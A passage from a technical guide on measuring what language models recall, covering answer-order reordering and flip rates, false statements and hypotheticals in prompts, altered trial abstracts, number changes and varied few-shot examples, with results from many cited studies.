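3. Gdańsk, Poznań, Warsaw, Kraków
4. Kraków, Gdańsk, Poznań, Warsaw

Each option now appears in each position exactly once. The model is right in all four orders on exactly the 60% of questions it knows. On the others it always picks A, which is correct in only one of the four orders.

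Two other models with the same knowledge help show what each score measures. When a question falls outside that knowledge, one model guesses at random each time, and the other gives the same wrong answer each time.

| On the 40% it doesn't know, the model | Right answer always at A | Never at A | Balanced | Right in all four orders | Questions that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| picks A | 100% | 60% | 70% | 60% | 40% |
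| guesses at random | 70% | 70% | 70% | 60.2% | 39.4% |
| keeps to one wrong option | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% |

The random guesser answers an unknown question correctly four times in a row once in 256 tries, which accounts for the extra 0.2 points. The model with fixed wrong beliefs never changes its answer, so a low flip rate doesn't mean that a model is right.

Requiring the right answer in all four orders is strict. The radiator question counts as a failure, although the model gave "heat" a good share of the probability in every position. Averaging the probabilities across the four orders can reveal such weak knowledge. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, asked a compressed version of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, what would be most useful at home in a power failure. It chose A in every order, so it was right only once, when A was "flashlights and extra batteries".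 But that option had the highest average probability over the four orders, at 38%, against 24% for the runner-up. Each option had been at A once, so the preference for A cancelled out.

Averaging raised the uncompressed model's accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8% across 1,200 questions. Testers have to say which score they used, since one measures whether an answer is robust and the other measures whether the model leans at all toward the right answer.

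Full reordering uses all 24 possible orders of four options, so a test of 500 facts takes 12,000 prompts instead of 2,000. With ten options, there are more than three million orders. Cyclic reordering mostly keeps the same neighbours together (Kraków comes directly after Warsaw in three of the four orders above), so it can miss flips that depend on which option precedes which. Ok and colleagues ran eight open models through all 24 orders on four benchmarks. On average, 37.7% of questions flipped under the cyclic orders and 47.2% under the full set. The two methods ranked the results almost identically, so four orders are enough to compare models but not to show that a particular answer never flips.

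Benchmarks of specialist facts have started to use the cyclic method. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026), which tests knowledge of genes, rotates the right answer through every answer position and combines the results. This rotation turned 2,710 questions into 9,010 prompts.

The tester should check for options such as "All of the above" and "both A and B" before reordering, because they stop making sense when the options move. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, point out a subtler problem with numerical answers. In more than 95% of MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, the options were originally in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. Shuffling removes that order as well as moving the right answer.

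Reordering also can't reveal a shortcut that depends on the content of the options. If the choices for Poland's capital are Warsaw, Madrid, Oslo and Rome, a model that merely associates Warsaw with Poland will answer correctly in all 24 orders. Using other Polish cities as the wrong options makes this shortcut less effective.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* checks for such giveaways by removing the question and putting the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If the model ignores what the options say, its accuracy in each position is just the rate at which it picks that position, so the four accuracies must add up to 100%. A sum well above 100% means that the options contain clues to the answer. For Amazon's Nova Pro the sum was 108.5%, an average of 27.1%, which the study could not distinguish from chance. Testers can also remove the options, though that changes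 the answer format and the grading.

### How often answers flip, and where they land

Many studies summarise a model's preference in one number. They count how often it chooses each letter and take the standard deviation of the four shares, which is zero when the model uses all letters equally. Ok and colleagues show that, under cyclic reordering, this number is the product of two others:

standard deviation of letter shares = flip rate × positional skew

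The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen text changes across the orders. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among those questions only. The equation holds because a question that doesn't flip adds one answer to each letter's total, so it can't make the totals uneven.

The model that picks A whenever it can't recall the answer does recall it for 60% of the questions, and these put 15% of all answers on each letter. The other 40% of answers are all A, so the shares are 55%, 15%, 15% and 15%, with a standard deviation of 0.173. This equals the flip rate, 0.4, multiplied by the skew among the flipping questions, which is 0.433 because all their answers are A. The random guesser flips almost as often but has a skew near zero.

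A single combined score can't distinguish a model that flips often with a slight skew toward certain letters from one that flips seldom with a strong skew. In tests of 41 open models (counting base and fine-tuned versions separately) on 12 benchmarks, more accurate models flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. The correlation between accuracy and skew was only −0.33. Flips were also concentrated on questions where the model's top two options were close in probability. When a question that flipped was compared with one that didn't, the flipped question had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. So a flip often marks a fact the model holds weakly or not at all, while the skew mostly reflects which letters it falls back on.

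PriDe, a correction for letter preference that Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides that out. In tests by Ok and colleagues, it reduced the skew towards certain letters but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Another method asks each question with the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplies the two probabilities for each option. This removed about a third of the flips. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions with a wrong answer that never changed rose by 6.2 points, so many of the answers that became stable were wrong.

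Using only an order and its reverse has another weakness. Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C. Across the two orders, a steady preference for earlier letters cancels out, but a preference for the two outer positions over the two inner ones does not.

A flip rate depends on how many answer orders are tested, so it means little unless the tester also reports that number. Khan and colleagues gave each question in eight orders, the four cyclic ones and the same four reversed. When they compared one forward order with one reversed order, Qwen3-0.6B gave different answers 41.6% of the time. Its answer changed at least once across the eight orders for 76.9% of the questions.

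### What reordering has found

In 2024, Gupta and colleagues shuffled the answer options of MMLU twice and counted how often ten open models were right in both the original order and a shuffled one. Every model scored lower on this measure than on the original test. The measure can't exceed the original score, because it counts only questions the model first got right, so it is more useful to compare the drop with the one that guessing would cause.

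If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its ordinary score is k + (1 − k)/4. Its chance of being right in two independent orders is k + (1 − k)/16. Solving the first expression for k and putting it into the second gives a prediction for each model:

| Model | Original score | Right in both orders | Prediction from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.3% | 75.3% | 75.4% |
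| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66.4% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 51.7% | 38.0% | 39.6% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 54.7% | 39.8% | 43.4% |

Of the ten models, Falcon is the furthest from its prediction. Lucky guesses would thus account for most of the fall, and a model that always picked A when unsure would show the same fall as one that guessed at random. The experiment is good evidence that MMLU scores include some luck, but much weaker evidence that these models favoured particular letters or positions.

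**ABCD** (Nowak and colleagues, February 2026) introduces NonsenseQA, a dataset of 1,000 "questions" made of random words. Each has four options, also made of random words, one of which is marked correct at random. No model can know the answers, so accuracy should be about 25%. Thirteen open models, each given five solved examples first, averaged at least 40%, and some had median scores above 95%.

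The models managed this because Nowak and colleagues moved the right answer to the same letter in the solved examples as in the test question, so a model could succeed by copying the letter. Some models openly reasoned from the examples in their output, while others used them without mentioning them. When Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters with dashes and asked for the full text of the option, median accuracy fell by 12.5 to 52 points. Several models fell close to 25%, though some stayed near 50%.

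The study changes the index and the few-shot examples together, and it shows why a tester should vary them separately. If the solved examples all have their answers at one letter, a high score at that letter may have nothing to do with recall or a built-in preference. ABCD doesn't include a counterfactual change, so it can't show how the three kinds of change compare on the same facts.

**Larger models, 2026.** Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the right answer at A for every MMLU question, then at B, C and D, and measured the gap between each model's best and worst score. For the model that picks A on the 40% it doesn't know, the gap would be 40 points. These are the gaps without solved examples:

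| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are steadier. The direct answers only weakly support this, since Qwen3-235B had nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B. Reasoning before answering made a clearer difference than size, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was steadier still in its "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning before the answer. In a recall test, reasoning reduces the effect of letters and positions, but it may also let the model work out an answer it couldn't recall directly.

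Good results in English don't guarantee good results in other languages. Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. The Chinese test used only 25 questions per subject, so small differences could be noise, but this gap is too large to dismiss as noise.

If a model's answer to a question flips when the options are reordered, it must be wrong in at least one order. With four orders, the flip rate therefore can't exceed four times the error rate, as Ok and colleagues note. A model with 95% accuracy can flip on at most 20% of questions, and one with 99% accuracy on at most 4%. When the questions are easy, a model may still prefer option A, but that preference seldom decides its answer.

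In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on five MMLU subjects, with the answer options in every possible order, using 24,000 calls. A preference for certain answer positions was detectable only where a model's ordinary accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. The leading models all score above that range on standard MMLU. Tamba argues that a lack of visible bias there means that bias can't be measured, not that the models are unbiased.

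The range depends partly on how many questions the tester asks, because a larger sample can reveal a smaller effect. The 24,000 calls allow only 50 questions per subject for each model, while Li and colleagues used the whole of MMLU and could measure gaps of a few points. Sample size is another reason to include obscure facts in a recall test, since a preference can show only on questions the model sometimes gets wrong.

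**Asking twice.** Ok and colleagues also tested three newer commercial models on 535 MMLU questions. These models can give different answers to an identical prompt, so the researchers asked the first order twice and compared the effect of repeating with the effect of reordering:

| Model | Answer changed on repeating the prompt | Answer changed on reordering the options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
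| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-6 Luna was the only model for which reordering the options changed the answer more often than repeating the same prompt did, beyond what chance would explain. Its flip rate across four orders was 34.2%, but it also often changed its answer when the prompt was repeated unchanged. Without the repeated prompt, a tester would have attributed all of those flips to the order of the options.

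### The order in which the prompt mentions things

A prompt can also pick out an item by its position in the prompt. Suppose the prompt states "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." If the tester swaps the two sentences, the answer to "What does Bob eat?" should still be the pear, but the answer to "What does the second person eat?" should change from the pear to the apple. These facts were not in the training data, so both questions test lookup in the prompt rather than recall from training.

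Some models have trouble finding an item in a list by its position. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models short lists of letters or words and asked for the item at a given position, counting from the start or from the end. They also gave models an item and asked for its position. The models first saw three solved examples showing how to count and how to answer. With lists of 20 letters, the open model Qwen3.5-9B found the right item 83.9% of the time when counting from the start but only 16.1% when counting from the end.

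The commercial model Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning turned off, misidentified the second-to-last of four letters 27% of the time. Given code with two branches, it usually got the second-to-last branch wrong, even though that is the first branch. It could count well enough to give the length of a list correctly every time it was asked.

When questions counted from the end, the smaller Qwen3.5-4B kept returning the same few places whatever the question asked for, much as the mid-sized GPT-3 models returned "George Washington" for every president. Reasoning helped the larger models most. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's average score across the tasks rose from 63% to 94%, while the two smallest models barely improved or got slightly worse.

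Zhang and colleagues' tentative explanation is that a model may tag each item in a list with a running number as it reads. To count from the start, it would only need to read off the tag. To count from the end, it would have to subtract one number from another, and the network may have no general way to do that.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* gives evidence for something like these tags. The study records a model's internal state just before it answers "What does Alice eat?" and again before "What does Bob eat?" It averages the difference between the two states over many prompts to get a direction it calls the ordinal vector. It then adds this vector to the model's state while the model answers a question about the first fact in a new list, with new names and foods. If the model finds facts by their order of mention, it should now answer with the second fact.

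With four facts in the list and a vector for each move from one fact to another, Qwen2.5-7B gave the answer the vector pointed to in 84.1% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 53.9% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36.2%. Random vectors of the same length almost never worked (0.01% at most). A vector computed from the questions without the facts also almost never worked, so the direction depends on the model having read the list.

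In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. When the models were asked about Carol, their internal states were closer to the usual state for a second fact than for a third in at least 96% of cases, so they were not only counting names. All of these are small open models. The range of results suggests that some rely on order of mention more than others.

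Position can also matter in longer prompts. Li and colleagues placed the document containing an answer among 19 others and moved it to five different places. In English, GPT-5.2's best and worst scores across these positions differed by 2.1 points, and Qwen3-1.7B's by 6.8. Listing several facts before a recall question may unintentionally cause a similar order effect. Even the order of two names in a comparison question can affect the answer.

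In studies of recall, lookup tests are mainly useful as a control for ordinal questions. Suppose a model answers "George Washington" when asked for the second president. The tester can put ten invented names in the prompt and ask for the second one. If the model fails there too, it may have trouble with ordinals in general, and its answer about presidents is weak evidence of what it learned in training. If it picks the right name, the error more likely comes from how it recalls the presidents. The names are invented because a model given a list of real presidents could answer from memory or from the prompt, and the tester couldn't tell which.

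## Adding false statements, swapping subjects and posing hypotheticals

Besides false statements and swapped subjects, counterfactual changes include hypotheticals, which ask the model to suppose something untrue and reason from it. The three call for different answers:

| Change | Prompt | Expected answer | Telling wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement to ignore | "The capital of Poland is London. Ignore that statement. What is the capital of Poland?" | Warsaw | London |
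| False statement to follow | "The capital of Poland is London. Answer only from that statement. What is the capital of Poland?" | London | Warsaw |
| Swapped subject | "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Hungary?" | Budapest | London |
| Hypothetical premise | "Suppose London were the capital of Poland. Which river would run through Poland's capital?" | The Thames | The Vistula |

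The added statement has to contradict the answer the model would give from memory. If the prompt says that Warsaw is the capital of Poland and the model answers "Warsaw", the answer could come from either the prompt or memory. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, tried to distinguish the two sources by comparing the internal states of nine open models with and without a document in the prompt. The comparison often showed whether a model had trained on the document, but not whether a particular answer came from it or from memory.

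Swapping the subject alone only creates another recall question, and a model that can't name Hungary's capital may not have learned it. The swap becomes a perturbation test when something in the prompt could lead the model to another answer, such as the false statement "The capital of Poland is London." The expected answer for Hungary is still "Budapest", even without an instruction, because the statement isn't about Hungary. A model that answers "London" is copying the city from the prompt regardless of the country. Scoring should include only countries whose capitals the model gives correctly without the false statement, and should count answers that repeat the planted city separately from other errors.

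### When "London" is the right answer

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave models the same false statement and question under two opposite instructions: "Ignore the context" and "Only listen to the context". After "The capital of France is London", the expected answer is "Paris" under one instruction and "London" under the other. A model passes only if it gets both right:

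pair accuracy = (items answered correctly under both instructions) / (all items)

A model that always repeats the prompt is right half the time on average, and so is one that always answers from memory. Both have a pair accuracy of zero. For Poland, the four possible results are:

| Told to ignore the statement | Told to follow it | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | London | The model follows the instruction |
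| London | London | It repeats the prompt |
| Warsaw | Warsaw | It answers from memory |
| London | Warsaw | It misreads the instructions |

A model that repeats the prompt may or may not have stored the capital, so the tester still needs to ask the plain question. After training on this task, small open versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2 reached 85% to 95% accuracy. Minder and colleagues then found a single direction in one layer's internal state that pushed each model towards answering from the prompt or from memory. The same direction worked in related models without the extra training. Whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory therefore seems to be partly separate from whether it has stored the fact.

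### The false-statement test in 2023

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick gave the model no instruction in their London experiment. They put the question in a question-and-answer format, had the model write a sentence and checked which of the two cities appeared in it.

Pythia-1.4B gave the true capital 43% of the time and the false one 26%. At least 31% of its answers therefore contained neither city, so a tester should report other answers as a third category. If the share of true capitals falls, the model may have switched to the false city or to something else.

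The researchers also counted how often each country and city appeared in the Pile, the 210 million documents on which Pythia trained. Models still gave the true capital more often when the country was common in those documents. They were also less likely to copy a common false capital, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Using only famous cities as false answers will therefore make memory look stronger.

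The researchers also changed the result without changing the prompt. When they multiplied the output of one attention head (a component that carries information from one token to another) by −0.7, Pythia-1.4B gave false capitals 86% of the time, up from 26%. The head mostly promoted geographical words, and the same adjustment did not work on a broader set of facts, so they concluded that the head carried knowledge of geography rather than a general preference for truth.

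### The same test on 31 models

The 31 models on which Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment in September 2026 came from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The researchers paired 218 countries with one another's capitals and dropped the few pairs in which the "false" city was also a correct answer, which left 47,299 prompts. They also tested five other relations. The table shows how often the models favoured the true answer despite the false statement, averaged over all 31, and how closely that share rose with size:

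| Relation | Prompts | Favoured the true answer | Rank correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official language | 193 | 58% | 0.43 |
| Capital | 47,299 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 532 | 22% | 0.80 |
| Book author | 500 | 18% | 0.81 |
| Company headquarters | 500 | 7% | 0.77 |
| Company founder | 203 | 7% | 0.81 |

These shares depend partly on how many of the facts each model knows, so Fouilhé and colleagues also asked the models for each fact without a false statement. Across the six relations, accuracy rose from 13% in the smallest Pythia model to 53% in the largest, and from 28% to 64% in the Qwen3 models without post-training. On capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters scored 85% or more.

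Capitals and languages are also the relations where model size mattered least. The strong correlation for authors and founders is probably partly due to larger models recalling more of the answers, so it is weaker evidence of resistance to false statements.

**Model size.** Even on capitals, bigger models did not always hold to memory more. Averaging the results across groups of countries gives these shares for Pythia:

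| Pythia model | Gave the true capital |
|---|---|
| 1B | 15% |
| 1.4B | 39% |
| 2.8B | 64% |
| 6.9B | 34% |
| 12B | 44% |

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick found that larger models relied more on memory, but the largest model they tested was Pythia-2.8B, where that reliance turned out to peak. Across the 31 models, reliance on memory tends to increase with size, but size poorly predicts how much any one model relies on memory.

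**Subject frequency.** Fouilhé and colleagues could not search most models' training data, so they used a general measure of how common each country's name is in written English. Of the 31 models, 17 gave the true capital clearly more often for countries with common names. Pythia-12B gave it for 11% of prompts about the tenth of countries with the rarest names and 75% of prompts about the tenth with the most common names.

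The effect was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The researchers suggest that these models may have trained on so much text that they learned even rare countries well, or that general word frequency is a poor match for the models' training data. A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it gave the true capital at most 2.4% of the time for any group of countries, which left little room for frequency to make a difference. The version of Qwen3-14B without post-training is better evidence that the effect is absent, because it gave the true capital 21% to 32% of the time in every group and no more often for common countries.

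Post-training is the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. On capitals, it lowered the share of true answers by an average of 10 percentage points in Qwen3 and 14 in the Reasoning versions of Ministral-3, but raised it by 41 in the Instruct versions. The changes were larger on some relations, such as book authors, where the share fell by 60 points in Qwen3-8B and rose by 62 in Ministral-3-8B Instruct. A base model's results therefore can't be assumed to hold for the assistant built on it.

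### What a few more words can do

Fouilhé and colleagues also inserted about 128 tokens of unrelated text on plant cells between the false statement and the question. The share of prompts on which Pythia-2.8B favoured the false capital rose from 29% to 93%. When they moved the biology text to the beginning, so that the false statement again came just before the question, the share was only 41%. Both prompts were the same length, so length alone can't explain the increase.

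The effect of neutral text also varies between models. It raised the share of false capitals by 16 points in the base version of Qwen3-4B, but lowered it by 28 points in the post-trained version and by 39 points in the base version of Ministral-3-3B. True statements about other countries' capitals had a different effect from the biology text. They reduced copying in all seven Pythia models except Pythia-2.8B.

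Replacing the bare statement with about 120 tokens of fluent text supporting the false claim increased false answers in all 31 models. For the base version of Qwen3-8B, the rate of false answers across the six relations rose from 39% to 97%. When the prompt stated the false capital twice, every Pythia model favoured it at least 85% of the time.

The paper's abstract says that wording alone can change reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points, while its conclusion says 95. The detailed results support 95, which is the gap for Qwen3-14B between the standard question and "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Without "Of course", the model still favoured the true capital in 71.0% of cases. The figure of 80 matches a comparison that covered only Pythia models, but the largest change among those was 89.8 points, in Pythia-12B.

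Most of the change in Qwen3-14B came from dropping the question-and-answer layout, before "Of course", which hints at common knowledge, was added. One possible reason is that a statement followed by "Q:" and "A:" looks like a reading exercise, in which the right answer is the one in the text. The experiment can't confirm this, and Fouilhé and colleagues say they don't know which features of the wording matter.

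**Negation.** It is tempting to read "London" as a sign that the model accepted the false statement. Fouilhé and colleagues checked this by changing the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London", which is true and gives no reason to answer "London". These are the shares of prompts on which each model still favoured the city in the statement over the true capital:

| Model | "is London" | "is not London" |
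|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 96% | 97% |
| Pythia-1B | 84% | 68% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 29% | 9% |
| Pythia-12B | 51% | 9% |

The smallest model copied a city from the statement regardless of the statement's meaning, while in Pythia-12B most of the effect depended on that meaning. Negation is easy to add to any false-statement test because it changes one word and leaves both cities in place.

### Whether a model has a fixed preference

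Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the preference for memory or context is not a stable property of a model. Their results support this well, so a claim that a model "trusts its memory" should be reported with the exact prompt used.

The results also depend on which facts are tested. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026), the share of answers that matched stored knowledge ranged from 15.9% on one dataset to 67.1% on another, before the researchers intervened in the model's internal state.

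The experiments on the 31 models don't show how current assistants behave in ordinary use. The models received raw text without the formatting that marks a user's message, and they could write only ten tokens, so a reasoning model had no room to notice the contradiction and discuss it. The researchers chose these limits so that every model would get identical prompts, and they left out commercial models because the method requires access to probabilities. A tester can still run the written-answer version on a commercial model, with the usual chat format and a longer answer. Replies like "Warsaw, although your message says London" would then be common, and the tester has to decide in advance how to score them.

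### Supposing something untrue

The word "suppose" makes it clear that the answer should follow from the premise, even if the premise is false. To test recall, the question should have an answer that isn't in the prompt. "Suppose London were the capital of Poland. What would Poland's capital be?" needs no recall, because the model can copy "London". If the question is instead which river would run through Poland's capital, the model has to accept the premise and recall that the Thames runs through London.

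The premise must also change the answer. If the supposed capital were Kraków, the river question would be useless, because Kraków and Warsaw are both on the Vistula.

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, use a similar question: if Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? The model has to set aside one fact (Paris is in France) and keep another (the Eiffel Tower is in Paris). They say a model can fail by ignoring the premise and answering "France", or by letting the premise affect its answers to unrelated questions.

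One question can't detect both failures. A model that repeats whatever country the prompt mentions will correctly answer "Italy" when the premise is relevant. To detect this, a tester also needs a question with an irrelevant premise, such as New York being in Canada. The Eiffel Tower would still be in France, so the answer "Canada" would show that the model had followed the premise too far. A model should pass both questions before it gets credit for either.

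Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 (with reasoning turned on) on yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing would score 50%. In each prompt, they asked the model to assume that one event causes another, and then asked about a possible consequence.

| Premise | Example | Accuracy without extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored knowledge | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
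| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | Near 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, and almost perfect for GPT-5 |

When the premise contradicted the models' stored knowledge, their answers sometimes followed the premise and sometimes the stored knowledge. Training GPT-4o on 160 worked examples brought its accuracy to about 90% on premises that added new information, but barely helped with contradictory ones. Similar training lowered the smaller Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on irrelevant premises. Teaching a model to accept premises may thus help it use relevant ones but also make it rely on irrelevant ones.

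The near-50% result is harder to interpret than it looks because the expected answers are debatable. Expanding deserts might give cacti more room, but heavy rain could still rot their roots. The standard prompt also asked whether one event "logically" causes another and then invited the model to extrapolate beyond the context, which leaves it unclear how much outside knowledge to use. Questions about capitals and rivers would avoid most of these problems. Both models are also out of date, so the figures don't necessarily describe current ones.

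Open-ended questions, such as how Europe would have developed if London had been Poland's capital, are even harder to score. *The Illusion of What If* (2026), which studies long answers to such questions, warns that a response can sound plausible while drifting from the premise. Short questions with one expected answer are safer for testing recall.

### Checking that the model understood the premise

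A model may answer a hypothetical wrongly because it did not take in the premise. To test for this, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, added a "counterfactual comprehension check", an easier question that depends on the same premise.

Their tasks tested skills, not facts. In one, models had to add 27 and 62 in base 9, where the answer is 100, instead of in base 10, where it is 89. To check whether they understood base 9, models only had to give the next whole number after a given one. A model that passes this check but fails the addition has understood the rule but can't apply it to the harder problem. Across 11 tasks, GPT-4 and three other models of its time usually did well on the checks but did worse on the changed tasks than on the ordinary ones.

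For a test of recall, the river question needs two checks:

1. "Suppose London were the capital of Poland. Under that supposition, what is Poland's capital?" The expected answer is London, and it shows that the model accepts the premise.
2. "Which river runs through London?" The expected answer is the Thames, and it shows that the model knows the fact it will need.

If the model passes both checks and still answers "the Vistula", it can accept the premise and recall the fact separately but has failed to combine them. If it fails the question about London, the hypothetical shows only that the model lacks a fact. Without the checks, a tester might confuse these two failures.

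### Setting an identifier against a document

The same conflict arises when a model is given a document that may have been in its training data. Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, tested whether models judge a clinical trial from its abstract or from prior knowledge of the trial. They asked three commercial models whether each of 250 cancer trials from seven medical journals had met its main goal. The models had to answer "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE".

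The researchers first removed information step by step, until only the DOI was left. A DOI is a string of characters that permanently identifies a publication and says almost nothing about its contents. They then reversed the reported result in each abstract, and finally put the trial's real DOI beside the altered text. For the altered abstracts, the expected answer was the reverse of the published result:

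| What the model saw | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Altered title and abstract | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Altered title and abstract, with the real DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The models nearly always followed the altered text, but they may still have remembered the trials. They were asked to classify a trial from the information provided, so the reversed result was the right answer, just as "London" is right when a model is told to follow the statement. To measure recall, a tester would have to ask for the published result, which would reverse the expected answers.

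The DOI-only row gives more evidence about memory. Always answering "POSITIVE" would have been correct for 58.4% of the trials, and two of the models scored only about five points higher. But GPT-5.2 called 76% of the positive trials and 45% of the negative ones positive, compared with 55% and 25% for Gemini and 63% and 37% for Claude. A model that got nothing from the DOI would have called both groups positive equally often, so the DOI did provide some information.

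That information may not be a memory of the trial, because part of a DOI can reveal the journal and year, and some journals may publish more positive trials than others. Windisch and colleagues suggest swapping DOIs between trials, or inventing DOIs with the same journal prefix and year. If a model does as well with invented DOIs as with real ones, it is using the journal and year rather than recalling the trial.

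Adding the real DOI to the altered text lowered Gemini's and Claude's scores by about one percentage point each, or two or three answers out of 250. Without repeated runs of the same prompts, this is weak evidence that the DOI shifted their answers back towards the published result.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini were also slightly more accurate on the altered abstracts than on the real ones. This may be because the edits stated the outcome more plainly. A tester can check for this with a paraphrase control, rewording the results section without reversing the findings.

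### Changing a number

Numbers allow very precise false statements. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) gave models a claim with a passage of evidence and asked whether the claim was true. They then changed the number in the claim. Some edits kept the claim true, such as writing "12" as "twelve". Others made it false, such as changing revenue of 5,000,000 dollars to "fifty million dollars" while the evidence still gave the original figure.

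These results are for claims that were true to begin with, and the models saw no solved examples. In the last three columns, the expected answer is "false":

| Model | Original claim | Random number | Negative percentage | Number hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 89% | 33% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 91% | 47% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 97% | 55% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 87% | 91% | 63% | 11% |

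The paper's abstract gives 62% as the largest drop for leading commercial models, but the paper also reports larger ones. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o fell by 73 points when the number was hidden, and the open Llama 3.3-70B fell by 83.

Hiding numbers caused the biggest drops, but it is also the most doubtful test. Aarnes and Setty replaced each digit with a "#" and counted the claim as false. A claim with its number hidden is arguably incomplete, not false, and models often filled the gap from the evidence and called the result true. They also tended to treat a minus sign in front of a percentage as a typo. "Can't tell" would be a fairer expected answer for a hidden number, but the test allowed only "true" or "false".

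The random numbers create a different scoring problem because they change the expected answer from "true" to "false". A model that called every claim false would go from 0% to 100%, so GPT-5's 13-point gain when the number is wrong may not be a real improvement. Giving credit only when the model accepts the original claim and rejects the altered version removes this effect, just as pair accuracy does for opposite instructions.

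NumPert gives the model evidence that contains the right number, so the model only has to compare it with the number in the claim. Removing the evidence would make this a test of factual recall. The model should judge "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969" true, even with the year written in words, and judge it false when the year is changed to 1971. The wrong number should be close to the right one, because a model can reject 1869 by knowing roughly when spaceflight began, but to reject 1971 it has to know the date of the landing more exactly.

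## Changing the solved examples in the prompt

Solved examples in the prompt can change a model's answer about Poland's capital without mentioning Poland. The model infers from them what kind of reply should come next, whereas a false statement about the capital contradicts the fact under test.

### What a model can pick up from examples

The prompt "Turkey:" needs solved examples to specify the task. After "Australia: Canberra" and "Brazil: Brasília", the task is to name the capital, so the expected answer is Ankara. After "Australia: Sydney" and "Brazil: São Paulo", the task is to name the largest city, so the expected answer is Istanbul. The examples also show the type of answer (a city) and its form (a bare name).

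When the prompt states the question explicitly, the solved examples can also lead a model to give true or false answers. Suppose the examples list Sydney as the capital of Australia and São Paulo as the capital of Brazil, and the model must then name the capital of Turkey. A model that answers "Istanbul" may be imitating the false answers, or it may be naming each country's largest city. Using false answers with no other obvious link to their countries, such as Nairobi for Australia and Oslo for Brazil, avoids this ambiguity.

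Models also copy incidental features of the examples, such as the order of the answers. In *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023) used questions with several right answers and listed the answers in each example alphabetically. The open model Llama 2 13B then put its own answers in alphabetical order about 94% of the time, compared with 51% to 59% when the example answers were in random order.

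### Changing one thing at a time

In each row below, the test question is "What is the capital of Poland?" and the prompt asks for true answers, so the expected answer is always Warsaw. Each example is shorthand for a full question and its answer.

| What changes | Solved examples |
|---|---|
| Starting prompt | France: Paris. Italy: Rome. Spain: Madrid |
| Number | Italy: Rome. Spain: Madrid |
| Order | Spain: Madrid. France: Paris. Italy: Rome |
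| Topic | Birthplace of Mozart: Salzburg. Of Beethoven: Bonn. Of Einstein: Ulm |
| Truth | France: Rome. Italy: Madrid. Spain: Paris |

The false examples contain exactly the same words as the true ones, paired differently. Warsaw should not appear among them, since a model might copy or avoid it simply because it appeared there.

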